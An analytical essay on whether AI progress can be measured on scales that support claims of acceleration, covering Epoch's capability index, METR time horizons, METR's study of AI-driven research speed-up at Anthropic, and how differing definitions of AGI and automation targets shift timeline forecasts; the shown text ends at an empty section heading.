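As AI systems have improved on tests, they have also improved at real work. Agents' success rates at OpenAI rose in the same months as their benchmark scores. METR's estimates of AI's effect on returning developers moved from a slowdown to a probable speed-up, even though the later trial was biased against finding one. If benchmark scores had risen only because AI companies trained models to pass the tests, we wouldn't expect to see both of these changes.

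The pace of improvement on tests has carried over to real work less consistently. Epoch's trend of 14 index points a year implies about 1.6 doublings of the 80% horizon in seven months, by the conversion that Naam criticises. The rough curves for OpenAI's own work give 1.4 doublings at 50% success but only 0.4 at 80%. The trend in test scores has therefore been a fair guide to how quickly agents become useful to someone who checks their work, but a poor guide to when that person can stop checking.

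Converting a test horizon directly into hours of a company's work has failed, even after allowing for experts' speed at the 80% threshold. A forecaster can correct for this by measuring the gap between test results and real results in the relevant kind of work, at the success rate that work requires, and then checking whether the gap is stable. OpenAI's data make this possible for AI research, but nobody has published comparable data for most other occupations.

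The weakest inference is from the tasks an AI can complete to how much work gets done. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, METR's 50% horizon grew about four and a half times. Over a similar period, METR's returning developers went from taking 119% as long with AI as without it to taking 82% as long, a fall of less than a third. An agent with a longer horizon can save a lot of time on the tasks it takes over, but to predict output, a forecaster also has to know what share of the job those tasks make up.

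## Is there a scale on which AI progress can be said to speed up?

Between o1 and GPT-5, Epoch's index rose from 142.7 to 150 and METR's horizon more than quadrupled. A chart of horizons in minutes bends sharply upwards, while a chart of the index is much closer to a straight line. Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argued in August 2026 that the two charts show essentially the same trend with the vertical axis stretched differently, and that neither axis measures capability itself. He thinks the measures are good enough to rank models, but not to establish how much better one model is than another or whether progress is accelerating.

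### Order, distance and ratio

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one value can be described as a multiple of another. For example, 200 kelvin is twice as hot as 100 kelvin, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water.

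Each kind of scale keeps its meaning under certain changes to its numbers.

| Scale | Changes that keep its meaning | Example | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that preserves the order | exam rankings | A is better than B |
| Interval | f(x) = ax + b, with a > 0 | degrees Celsius | this year's gain was larger than last year's |
| Ratio | f(x) = ax, with a > 0 | kelvin, minutes | A is twice B |

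Progress accelerates if later gains are larger than earlier ones over the same length of time, so measuring acceleration requires at least an interval scale. If a measure reads 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years, progress looks steady. If we square the numbers, we get 100, 400 and 900, and progress seems to speed up. If we take base-10 logarithms, we get 1, 1.30 and 1.48, and it seems to slow down. All three versions put the years in the same order, so if the measure is only ordinal, we have no reason to prefer one of them.

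Minutes and percentages of questions answered are already ratio scales, but Lewis points out that people rarely care about the score itself. An analyst has to infer from the score the ability that the test is supposed to measure, and then infer from that ability whatever matters in practice. Rankings can still hold even if both inferences are imprecise. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Similarly, sprinting speed has a true zero, and a faster footballer is better, all else equal, but nobody would conclude that running 10% faster makes a player 10% better at football.

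The value of a given gain also depends on the job. An autopilot may be useless until it almost never fails, whereas a system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even if it rarely succeeded.

### Where the index gets its steps

Lewis doubts that a 10-point gap means the same everywhere on Epoch's index, though Epoch intends it to. Lewis's reason is that the size of the gap depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes between ability and score. The table shows the distances in ability between three hypothetical models that score 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark, under three assumptions about the curve. Each curve has its own units.

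| Assumed curve | 50% to 73% | 73% to 88% | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's S-curve | 1.0 | 1.0 | steady |
| Straight line | 23 | 15 | slowing |
| Lopsided S-curve, exp(−e^(−x)) | 0.79 | 0.90 | accelerating |

Straight lines fitted Ho and colleagues' data equally well, so the quality of the fit doesn't settle the choice. In practice the choice matters less than the table suggests, because the index combines many benchmarks and a model near the ceiling of one usually scores near the middle of another. Lewis himself calls this problem relatively minor. He finds that index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, and that the broad trend would look similar with a different curve.

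He is more worried that the tests change along with the models. Ranking models has this problem in an extreme form. One much stronger model raises the top rank by one place, but the same improvement released as a hundred small upgrades raises it by a hundred. Epoch's index doesn't count releases this way, but it depends on benchmarks designed to distinguish between current models, and each new set of tests may stretch or compress the scale.

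Epoch's fitted benchmark slopes correct for this only if all the benchmark curves have the same shape, apart from being shifted and stretched. Without this assumption, an analyst can recover the models' order but not the distances between them. The analyst could instead select benchmarks that all have the same slope. Equal steps would then have an exact meaning in terms of a model's odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, but those odds are only loosely linked to the ability behind the answers.

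### Winning odds

Chess has a scale of this kind that people find natural. Under the Elo system, the chance that player A beats player B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

where S is a player's rating. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 between two masters or two beginners. Converting each rating to a strength of 10^(S/400) produces a ratio scale. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds against every opponent, and a player with zero strength would always lose.

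We can treat a benchmark as an opponent and each correct answer as a win. On the maths test, the person with 6 out of 10 has odds of 3 to 2 and the person with 4 has odds of 2 to 3, so the first is 2.25 times as strong by this measure. But 2.25 is the ratio of their odds of answering such questions correctly, which need not be the ratio of their mathematical ability. Elo ratings avoid this problem in chess because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it. Even there, the best computer programs practically never lose to people, which makes their odds almost infinite, but hardly anyone would say that they are infinitely better at chess. Most work has no opponent, so it has no wins to count.

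### Minutes or doublings

Time horizons seem to avoid these problems, because minutes have a true zero and a clear meaning. Lewis tests whether they do, using METR's estimates of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for the next version, Opus 4.6.

| Step | In minutes | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) to Opus 4.5 | 289.5 | 6.4 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 426 | 1.3 |

If capability rises in proportion to the horizon in minutes, the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks nobody believes that. Counted in doublings, the update was about a fifth as large as the advance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, which is far more plausible. Even this figure is uncertain, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Compared with 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, that could mean anything from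 almost no improvement to 3.8 doublings.

Lewis offers a reason to count in doublings. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, and a less able person takes some multiple of an abler person's time. Psychologists have found this pattern in data ranging from reaction times to online tests. In METR's data, a model's time horizon doubles with about every additional 6% of the tasks it completes. A steady rise in the number of tasks solved therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon, which may reflect how much longer people take as tasks get harder more than anything about AI.

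Hours are a reasonable unit for forecasting wages, because employers pay for work by the hour. But using them assumes that a horizon translates into hours of useful work, and the success rates inside OpenAI suggest that it doesn't. If we measured people the same way, a mathematician with a doctorate would also be many thousands of times better at maths than a child learning times tables.

If progress is measured in doublings, exponential growth counts as steady progress, and acceleration means that the doublings are coming faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that the rate of improvement is accelerating and cites the length of tasks that models can complete. METR's estimates point that way, since its recent doubling times are about half the original seven months.

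Forecasters can also easily assume equal steps without noticing. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the rise in index points between Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the horizon, from 12 hours to 87. This conversion assumes that every index point equals the same fraction of a doubling, even beyond the range of METR's older suite.

### The bend of 2024

Epoch's index and METR's time horizons both started to rise faster in 2024. Both scales already allow for exponential growth, so the change can't be dismissed as ordinary exponential growth plotted on a linear scale. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* describes the slope of Epoch's index as roughly doubling around the arrival of reasoning models and staying roughly constant before and after. As *METR Time Horizons* points out, METR had only six data points when it first suggested that progress might have sped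 up, though later models have kept to the faster trend.

Lewis suggests that the tests may have produced the bend. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where such models are strongest. By his calculation, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Without Epoch's penalty on extreme values, which pulls the slopes closer together, the newer slopes are about twice as steep.

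Those two figures allow a rough check. If the newer benchmarks are really twice as steep but the program treats them as 1.5 times as steep, it overstates gains on them by a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.33. Steady progress would then look like a one-third acceleration, well short of a doubling, so the slopes alone probably don't explain the whole bend. Lewis also argues that adding many reasoning tests changes what the index measures. A model that is especially good at reasoning then gains points partly because the index gives more weight to reasoning.

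METR's suite also combines two kinds of task, and models' progress picked up at about the point where they had mastered the single-step tasks and moved on to longer ones. If a long task is a chain of steps, a small gain in reliability at each step has a large effect on the chance of finishing the task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a model that is right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time.

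If an analyst changes all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, its estimated horizon falls by about a quarter, because the curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. This odd result supports Lewis's view that the short and long tasks don't belong on one curve.

The usual reply is that several measures show the same acceleration. Epoch compared its index with a subset of mathematics benchmarks, time horizons and a single benchmark called WeirdML. Progress sped up in 2024 on the mathematics benchmarks and time horizons, but not on WeirdML. Lewis notes that WeirdML separates models less sharply than the newer tests, as his explanation requires. But he calls the evidence far from conclusive, and one benchmark is a weak control.

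Looking at each company separately gives a better test. According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 acceleration was an acceleration of OpenAI's models, which then overtook the rest. Anthropic's trend didn't steepen until late 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score on Epoch's index in mid-2024, so if the scale had simply stretched above that level, Anthropic's next models should have shown faster gains too. This is evidence against the simplest version of Lewis's explanation, but not against the version in which new tests favour reasoning models, because OpenAI had those first.

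### METR's study inside Anthropic

The dispute about 2025 and 2026 starts from evidence that outsiders can't see. METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own version of the capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times the earlier rate.

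Part of the estimate comes from models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR attributes its higher figure to the newer models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the present speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, with great uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the contributions are additive, AI assistance adds 0.8 times the old pace, and Anthropic would be moving 1.2 times as fast as before without it. People still direct the work, and METR's interviewees said most of the gain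 came from AI assistance rather than from research AI does alone.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who didn't work on the study, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must be working about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms improve faster, their pace has to more than double. Ho and colleagues' estimates give a similar figure. Algorithms contributed 0.3 of 0.55 capability units a year, so doubling the total to 1.1 requires 0.85 from algorithms, or 2.8 times as much.

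Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of computing power hasn't changed, effective labour in Cotra's simple model must grow by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Because the size of the speed-up is uncertain, she gives a range of 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Her guess for today is about 10 times, since ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure of about 12 in informal polls, but METR regards these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

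Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The public can see the index, which is the kind of evidence Lewis distrusts, but must take METR's word that the rest supports the conclusion.

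METR concedes that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. It also thinks the figure could turn out too low as AI takes over more of the research.

### A jump, a late start or more money?

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same index differently. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who presented METR's findings for 80,000 Hours, he points out that Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. If we allow for that jump, the line afterwards rises only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep also fits well.

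| Reading | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| One continuous bend in Anthropic's index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| dprkay, jump plus a steeper line | 1.63 |
| Ord, allowing for a one-off jump | about 1.4 |

These readings lead to different forecasts. The recent line in METR's chart rises about 29 points a year on Anthropic's scale, roughly double the earlier pace of about 15. If Ord is right, next year's gain would be about 21 points unless there is another jump. METR varied the statistical method, the benchmarks and the models, and nearly every version still gave about a doubling. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris adds that the index wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion. That defence may well be correct, but outsiders can't check it against the redacted evidence.

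Anthropic may also have been catching up. nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up once, about twofold and roughly a year apart, and that the industry's best models are not improving four times as fast as before. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up. Anthropic's may have had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and come later. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the finding with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

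A total can accelerate even if none of its parts does. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Dollars have a true zero, so the scale isn't in doubt. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times, and the total sped up because Anthropic's share of it increased. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because people care about them directly, but they too need to be broken down by company before anyone infers that the technology is advancing faster.

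Other sceptics accept that the pace has increased but attribute the increase to rising inputs. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes for himself, points out that AI research uses computing to run the models that write code and design experiments, as well as for training. Every leading company has greatly expanded the computing it uses to run these models since METR's baseline period. Ball reports that some critics attribute Anthropic's progress to capital spending on computing, which is growing even faster than capability.

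Ball's point is compatible with METR's attribution to AI assistance, because AI assistance runs on this computing. It matters for how long the acceleration can last. If a company triples its research spending and moves twice as fast, its progress per dollar falls by a third, and it can keep accelerating only while someone pays. dprkay estimates that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers doubled their spending on AI in about five weeks last summer, to $7,500 a day at list prices, and that only a few more doublings are affordable. Anthropic has also been hiring. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned this, and one called it the biggest factor.

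Anthropic's safety policy depends on the disputed number. Its threshold is reached when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market launch that it has crossed its threshold.

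The factor of two is a ratio between two slopes. Changing the index's zero point or unit wouldn't affect it, but a nonlinear rescaling would. If a point gained in 2026 represents only three-quarters as much improvement as a point gained in 2024, the ratio falls from 1.97 to 1.48. If it represents half as much, there has been no acceleration. Neither the index nor its confidence interval shows how much improvement a point in 2026 represents compared with a point in 2024.

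### The comparison with temperature

People measured temperature usefully long before they understood it, and AI researchers might do the same with capability. Early thermometers had faults like those of benchmarks. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils, so each liquid worked only within a certain range, and the two don't expand in quite the same way. Scientists improved the instruments and the theory together until they had a scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid.

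Lewis accepts that this could happen with AI but sees two disadvantages compared with thermometry. The thermometer liquids gave nearly the same scale, whereas the index is close to linear and the horizon is exponential. Researchers could also check a thermometer against fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water.

The difference in shape is less serious than it seems. Lewis finds that the logarithm of the horizon correlates well with Epoch's index, so the two measures roughly agree when the horizon is counted in doublings. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a distortion like those in early thermometers. However, the agreement between the two measures only moderately supports equal steps, because both rely heavily on the same sorts of tasks and on the same S-curve.

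Training compute might provide a more stable scale, because researchers can count operations without using any benchmark. They could define a unit of progress as the improvement a model gets from ten times as much training compute under a fixed recipe. Equal steps would then mean equal multiples of compute, and "twice as fast" would have a definite meaning. However, Ho and colleagues' estimates of that improvement varied too much between model families to provide a reliable unit, and such a unit still wouldn't measure how much an improvement is worth to anyone.

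### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some claims about AI progress depend only on how models rank and on their dates. If the tests rank the models correctly, these claims stay true under any rescaling of the scores that preserves that ranking.

| Claim | Survives? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | yes | needs only their order |
| DeepSeek's best model was about nine months behind the leaders | yes | compares the dates at which each reached the same level |
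| The compute needed for a given level falls sixfold a year | yes | compares operations at equal capability |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a bigger step than GPT-3 to GPT-4 | no | compares distances at different levels |
| Anthropic made two years of progress in one | no | compares distances at different levels |
| Capability grows exponentially | no | needs a ratio scale |

Estimates of the surviving claims can still be wrong, and the claim about compute currently relies on a fitted curve. But we could in principle establish the compute claim by training models to a fixed level of performance in successive years and counting the operations used.

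Lewis allows for slightly more than a ranking. People can sometimes tell that one gap is larger than another without having a unit for either, as when they judge that the United States and North Korea are further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States. By that standard, it is reasonable to call the advance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 larger than the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, since the first includes the second. Claiming that progress in 2026 was 1.9 times as fast as in 2025 requires much more precision.

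Forecasters can restate some claims of acceleration so that they don't depend on the scale. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic overtook OpenAI on Epoch's index, which means that it gained ground on a rival whatever the scale. "Two years of progress in one" would hold if another company had actually taken two years to cover the same range that Anthropic covered in one. And if the compute needed to reach a fixed level fell sixfold in one year and twentyfold in the next, algorithms would be improving faster in a unit that doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark.

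## How the choice of meaning moves a timeline forecast

A forecast date needs a target clear enough for people to agree on when AI has reached it, but it doesn't need a scale with equal steps. Forecasters choose very different targets, so two people with identical beliefs about the future can publish dates decades apart.

### Two questions about human-level AI

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimate when high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimate when full automation of labour will be possible, meaning that someone could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

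An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet respondents have always put full automation much later. The table shows the years in which their combined forecasts reach a 50% chance. Its last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which covers the round that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

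| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The survey paper offers no full explanation for the gap, but suggests that differences in definition and wording may contribute. Slow adoption shouldn't be the reason, because both questions are about what machines could do. Different people answered each question, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual gave contradictory answers. Perhaps respondents pictured a long list of test problems when they read "every task", and surgeons and plumbers when they read "every occupation".

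The way AI Impacts combines answers can magnify such an effect. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group fits a probability curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Suppose 45% of respondents think an event has practically no chance of happening this century. The combined probability can reach 50% only when the other 55% of respondents average about 91% (0.5/0.55). A wording that creates more doubters can therefore delay the combined date by decades, even if no one else changes their answer.

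The format of the question also affects the forecast. Half of the respondents name the years in which they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half give probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects as a well-documented weakness of expert surveys.

The newest dates are also a poor guide to what researchers think now. The researchers answered in the month OpenAI released o1, before the release of any model that has set records since. AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences AI Impacts used to build its list. But these problems don't explain the gap, which was even larger in the two earlier rounds.

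### What the other dates refer to

Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the development of AI with a particular ability, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and human extinction.

In July 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus showed two dates for AGI, August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The later target is harder and requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car. Someone who cites "the Metaculus date for AGI" can therefore choose between forecasts about four years apart.

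The Forecasting Research Institute sets a more demanding threshold. It surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median expert's date is 2050. Superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, said 2047.

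The condition makes these dates earlier. Suppose someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and their median date is 2050 on the condition that it does. Their overall probability reaches 50% some time after 2050, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8).

The panel also expected AI to have large effects well before AGI. In 2025 its median expert predicted that AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A reader who assumes that AI will start to have large effects only when AGI arrives would therefore misread the panel's forecast by at least ten years.

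Some researchers think AGI is already here. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The sample is small, but researchers who had read the same definition still disagreed about whether AGI exists, probably because "a wide range" and "well-trained" are so open to interpretation.

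### Would the company rather lose its people or its AI?

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has used several targets in the past two years, most of them narrower than AGI. The original scenario relied on a "superhuman coder", which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

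By 2026 the AI Futures Project had switched to forecasting the arrival of an "Automated Coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for this was mid-2028, down from late 2029.

Human engineers can still be useful to a company that has an Automated Coder. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 100 units of software a year without AI, AI could produce 150 without engineers, and the two could produce 400 together. The company would rather give up its engineers than its AI, so it has an Automated Coder, but laying off the engineers would cut its output by more than 60%.

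In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) turned to two harder targets in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Unless someone deliberately slows AI development, they all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

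In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI's results on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient quality, with success rates of 88% to 97%. A forecast about tasks is easier to satisfy than one about jobs. If a day's work consisted of ten such tasks and failures were independent, AI would complete all ten 28% to 74% of the time.

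| Forecaster | Target | What counts | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | high-level machine intelligence | quality and cost of work | better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents | full automation of labour | quality and cost of work | the same for every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus | weakly general AI | a set of tests | passing all of them | August 2028 |
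| Metaculus | first general AI system | harder tests, including robotics | passing all of them | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AGI | comparison with professionals | above the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | a company's preference | AI worth more than all human engineers | mid-2028 |
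| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | a company's preference | AI worth more than the best human researchers | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | comparison with experts | better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mertens and colleagues | text-based work tasks | workers' ratings | 88–97% success at minimal quality | 2030 |

Definitions explain many of the differences in this table, but they can't explain why Lifland's group expects AI to reach its threshold so much sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does. The group's threshold, beating top experts at virtually all tasks, is at least roughly as hard as the panel's, beating 90th-percentile professionals in every desk job. Yet the group thinks AI could well reach its threshold by the end of 2027, while the panel's median is 2050. If both used the same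 threshold, the gap would probably be wider.

The panel answered in April and May, before the evidence that moved Lifland's group in November. Recent experience also counts against late dates. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. However, 18 months is too short a record to show who is right about 2050.

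### Six estimates for one event

Even with the target fixed, a forecaster has to choose which measure of capability to extrapolate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) why they no longer wanted to depend on METR's time horizon. Nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as models improve.

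Changing the required horizon can move a forecast date without any new evidence about AI. In its April update, the group cut the 80% horizon it thought necessary from three years to one. That requires 1.6 fewer doublings, so at one doubling every four months, a simple extrapolation would reach the target about six months sooner.

Their favourite alternative is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they estimate how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles. As a formula,

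time to target = *D* × log₂((*U*\* − 1)/(*U* − 1))

*D* is the doubling time, *U* is today's uplift and *U*\* is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide. If AI makes engineers three times as fast today and the target is 33 times, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 2 to 32, which takes four doublings. These values are invented, but a forecaster would have to supply real estimates of them. This method still needs a threshold, but defines it in terms of useful work, which is closer to the event forecasters want to date.

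The November update gives several estimates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing ideas and experiments worth pursuing.

| What the forecast extrapolates or models | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, filtered to match METR's estimate of AI's effect on progress | February 2027 |
| Research taste, at its recent rate of growth | July or September 2027 |
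| Extra uplift from each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much faster they work | mid-2028 |

The earliest and latest of the six estimates are about 16 months apart. Most rely on recent data from the same company, so they aren't independent. The group says METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest single influence on its new forecast, and warns that it wrote the post quickly and may have made modelling errors. The full model's estimate is also later if the model has to match a smaller speed-up in May as well as the one in November.

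The forecast changed by more than the headline dates suggest, because the November target is harder. The headline date moved by about a year, from "mid-2028" in April to "2027" in November, while Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher alone moved from about 2030 to 2027. Under the group's most aggressive model before the update, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much by November as METR's report implied.

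From the same evidence and for the same target, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks some forecasters are treating a serious possibility as the baseline. This is a modest but real disagreement about how quickly AI will improve.

### The same beliefs and three dates

A worked example can separate the effect of a definition from the effect of a belief. The target is an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a working month. If *h* is today's horizon in hours and *D* is its doubling time, the wait is

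time to target = *D* × log₂(160/*h*)

The previous sections provide two starting points for October 2026. Benchmark results converted into hours give an 80% horizon of about 8.8 hours, while Naam estimates about 16 minutes for real work inside OpenAI.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time to target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 hours (benchmark) | 3.6 months | 4.2 | 15 months | January 2028 |
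| 16 minutes (real work) | 3.6 months | 9.2 | 33 months | July 2029 |
| 16 minutes (real work) | 12 months | 9.2 | 9.2 years | early 2036 |

The forecasts of January 2028 and July 2029 could both be right, because the first is about tasks in a test suite and the second is about tasks a company's staff hand to agents. If two people argue over these dates, most of their disagreement should disappear once each says which tasks they mean.

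By contrast, the July 2029 and early 2036 forecasts contradict each other. Both are for real work and start from the same horizon, so they differ by six and a half years only because they assume different growth rates for it. If the real-work horizon doubles only once a year, it will reach 38 minutes by January 2028, when the benchmark horizon reaches 160 hours. The benchmark horizon would then be about 250 times as long as the real-work horizon, compared with 33 times now. Whether the gap will widen this much is an empirical question.

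Forecasters can also mistake the choice of success rate for a belief. The benchmark horizon would reach 160 hours in about seven months at a 50% success rate, compared with about 15 months at 80%.

The size of today's gap is also in dispute. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% horizon on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies is only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that the gap isn't growing quickly. If that ratio applied to the 80% horizon in this example, the horizon on real work would start at about three to four and a half hours and reach the target in 19 to 21 months. The same post estimates horizons about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. Multiplying 8.8 hours by 20 gives 176 hours, so AI may already have reached the target on those tasks.

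Naam and Redwood Research may differ partly because they use different success rates or count different people's working time. But better definitions alone won't reconcile them, because Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is widening, while Redwood Research's post describes a roughly stable one.

### Is automating AI research enough?

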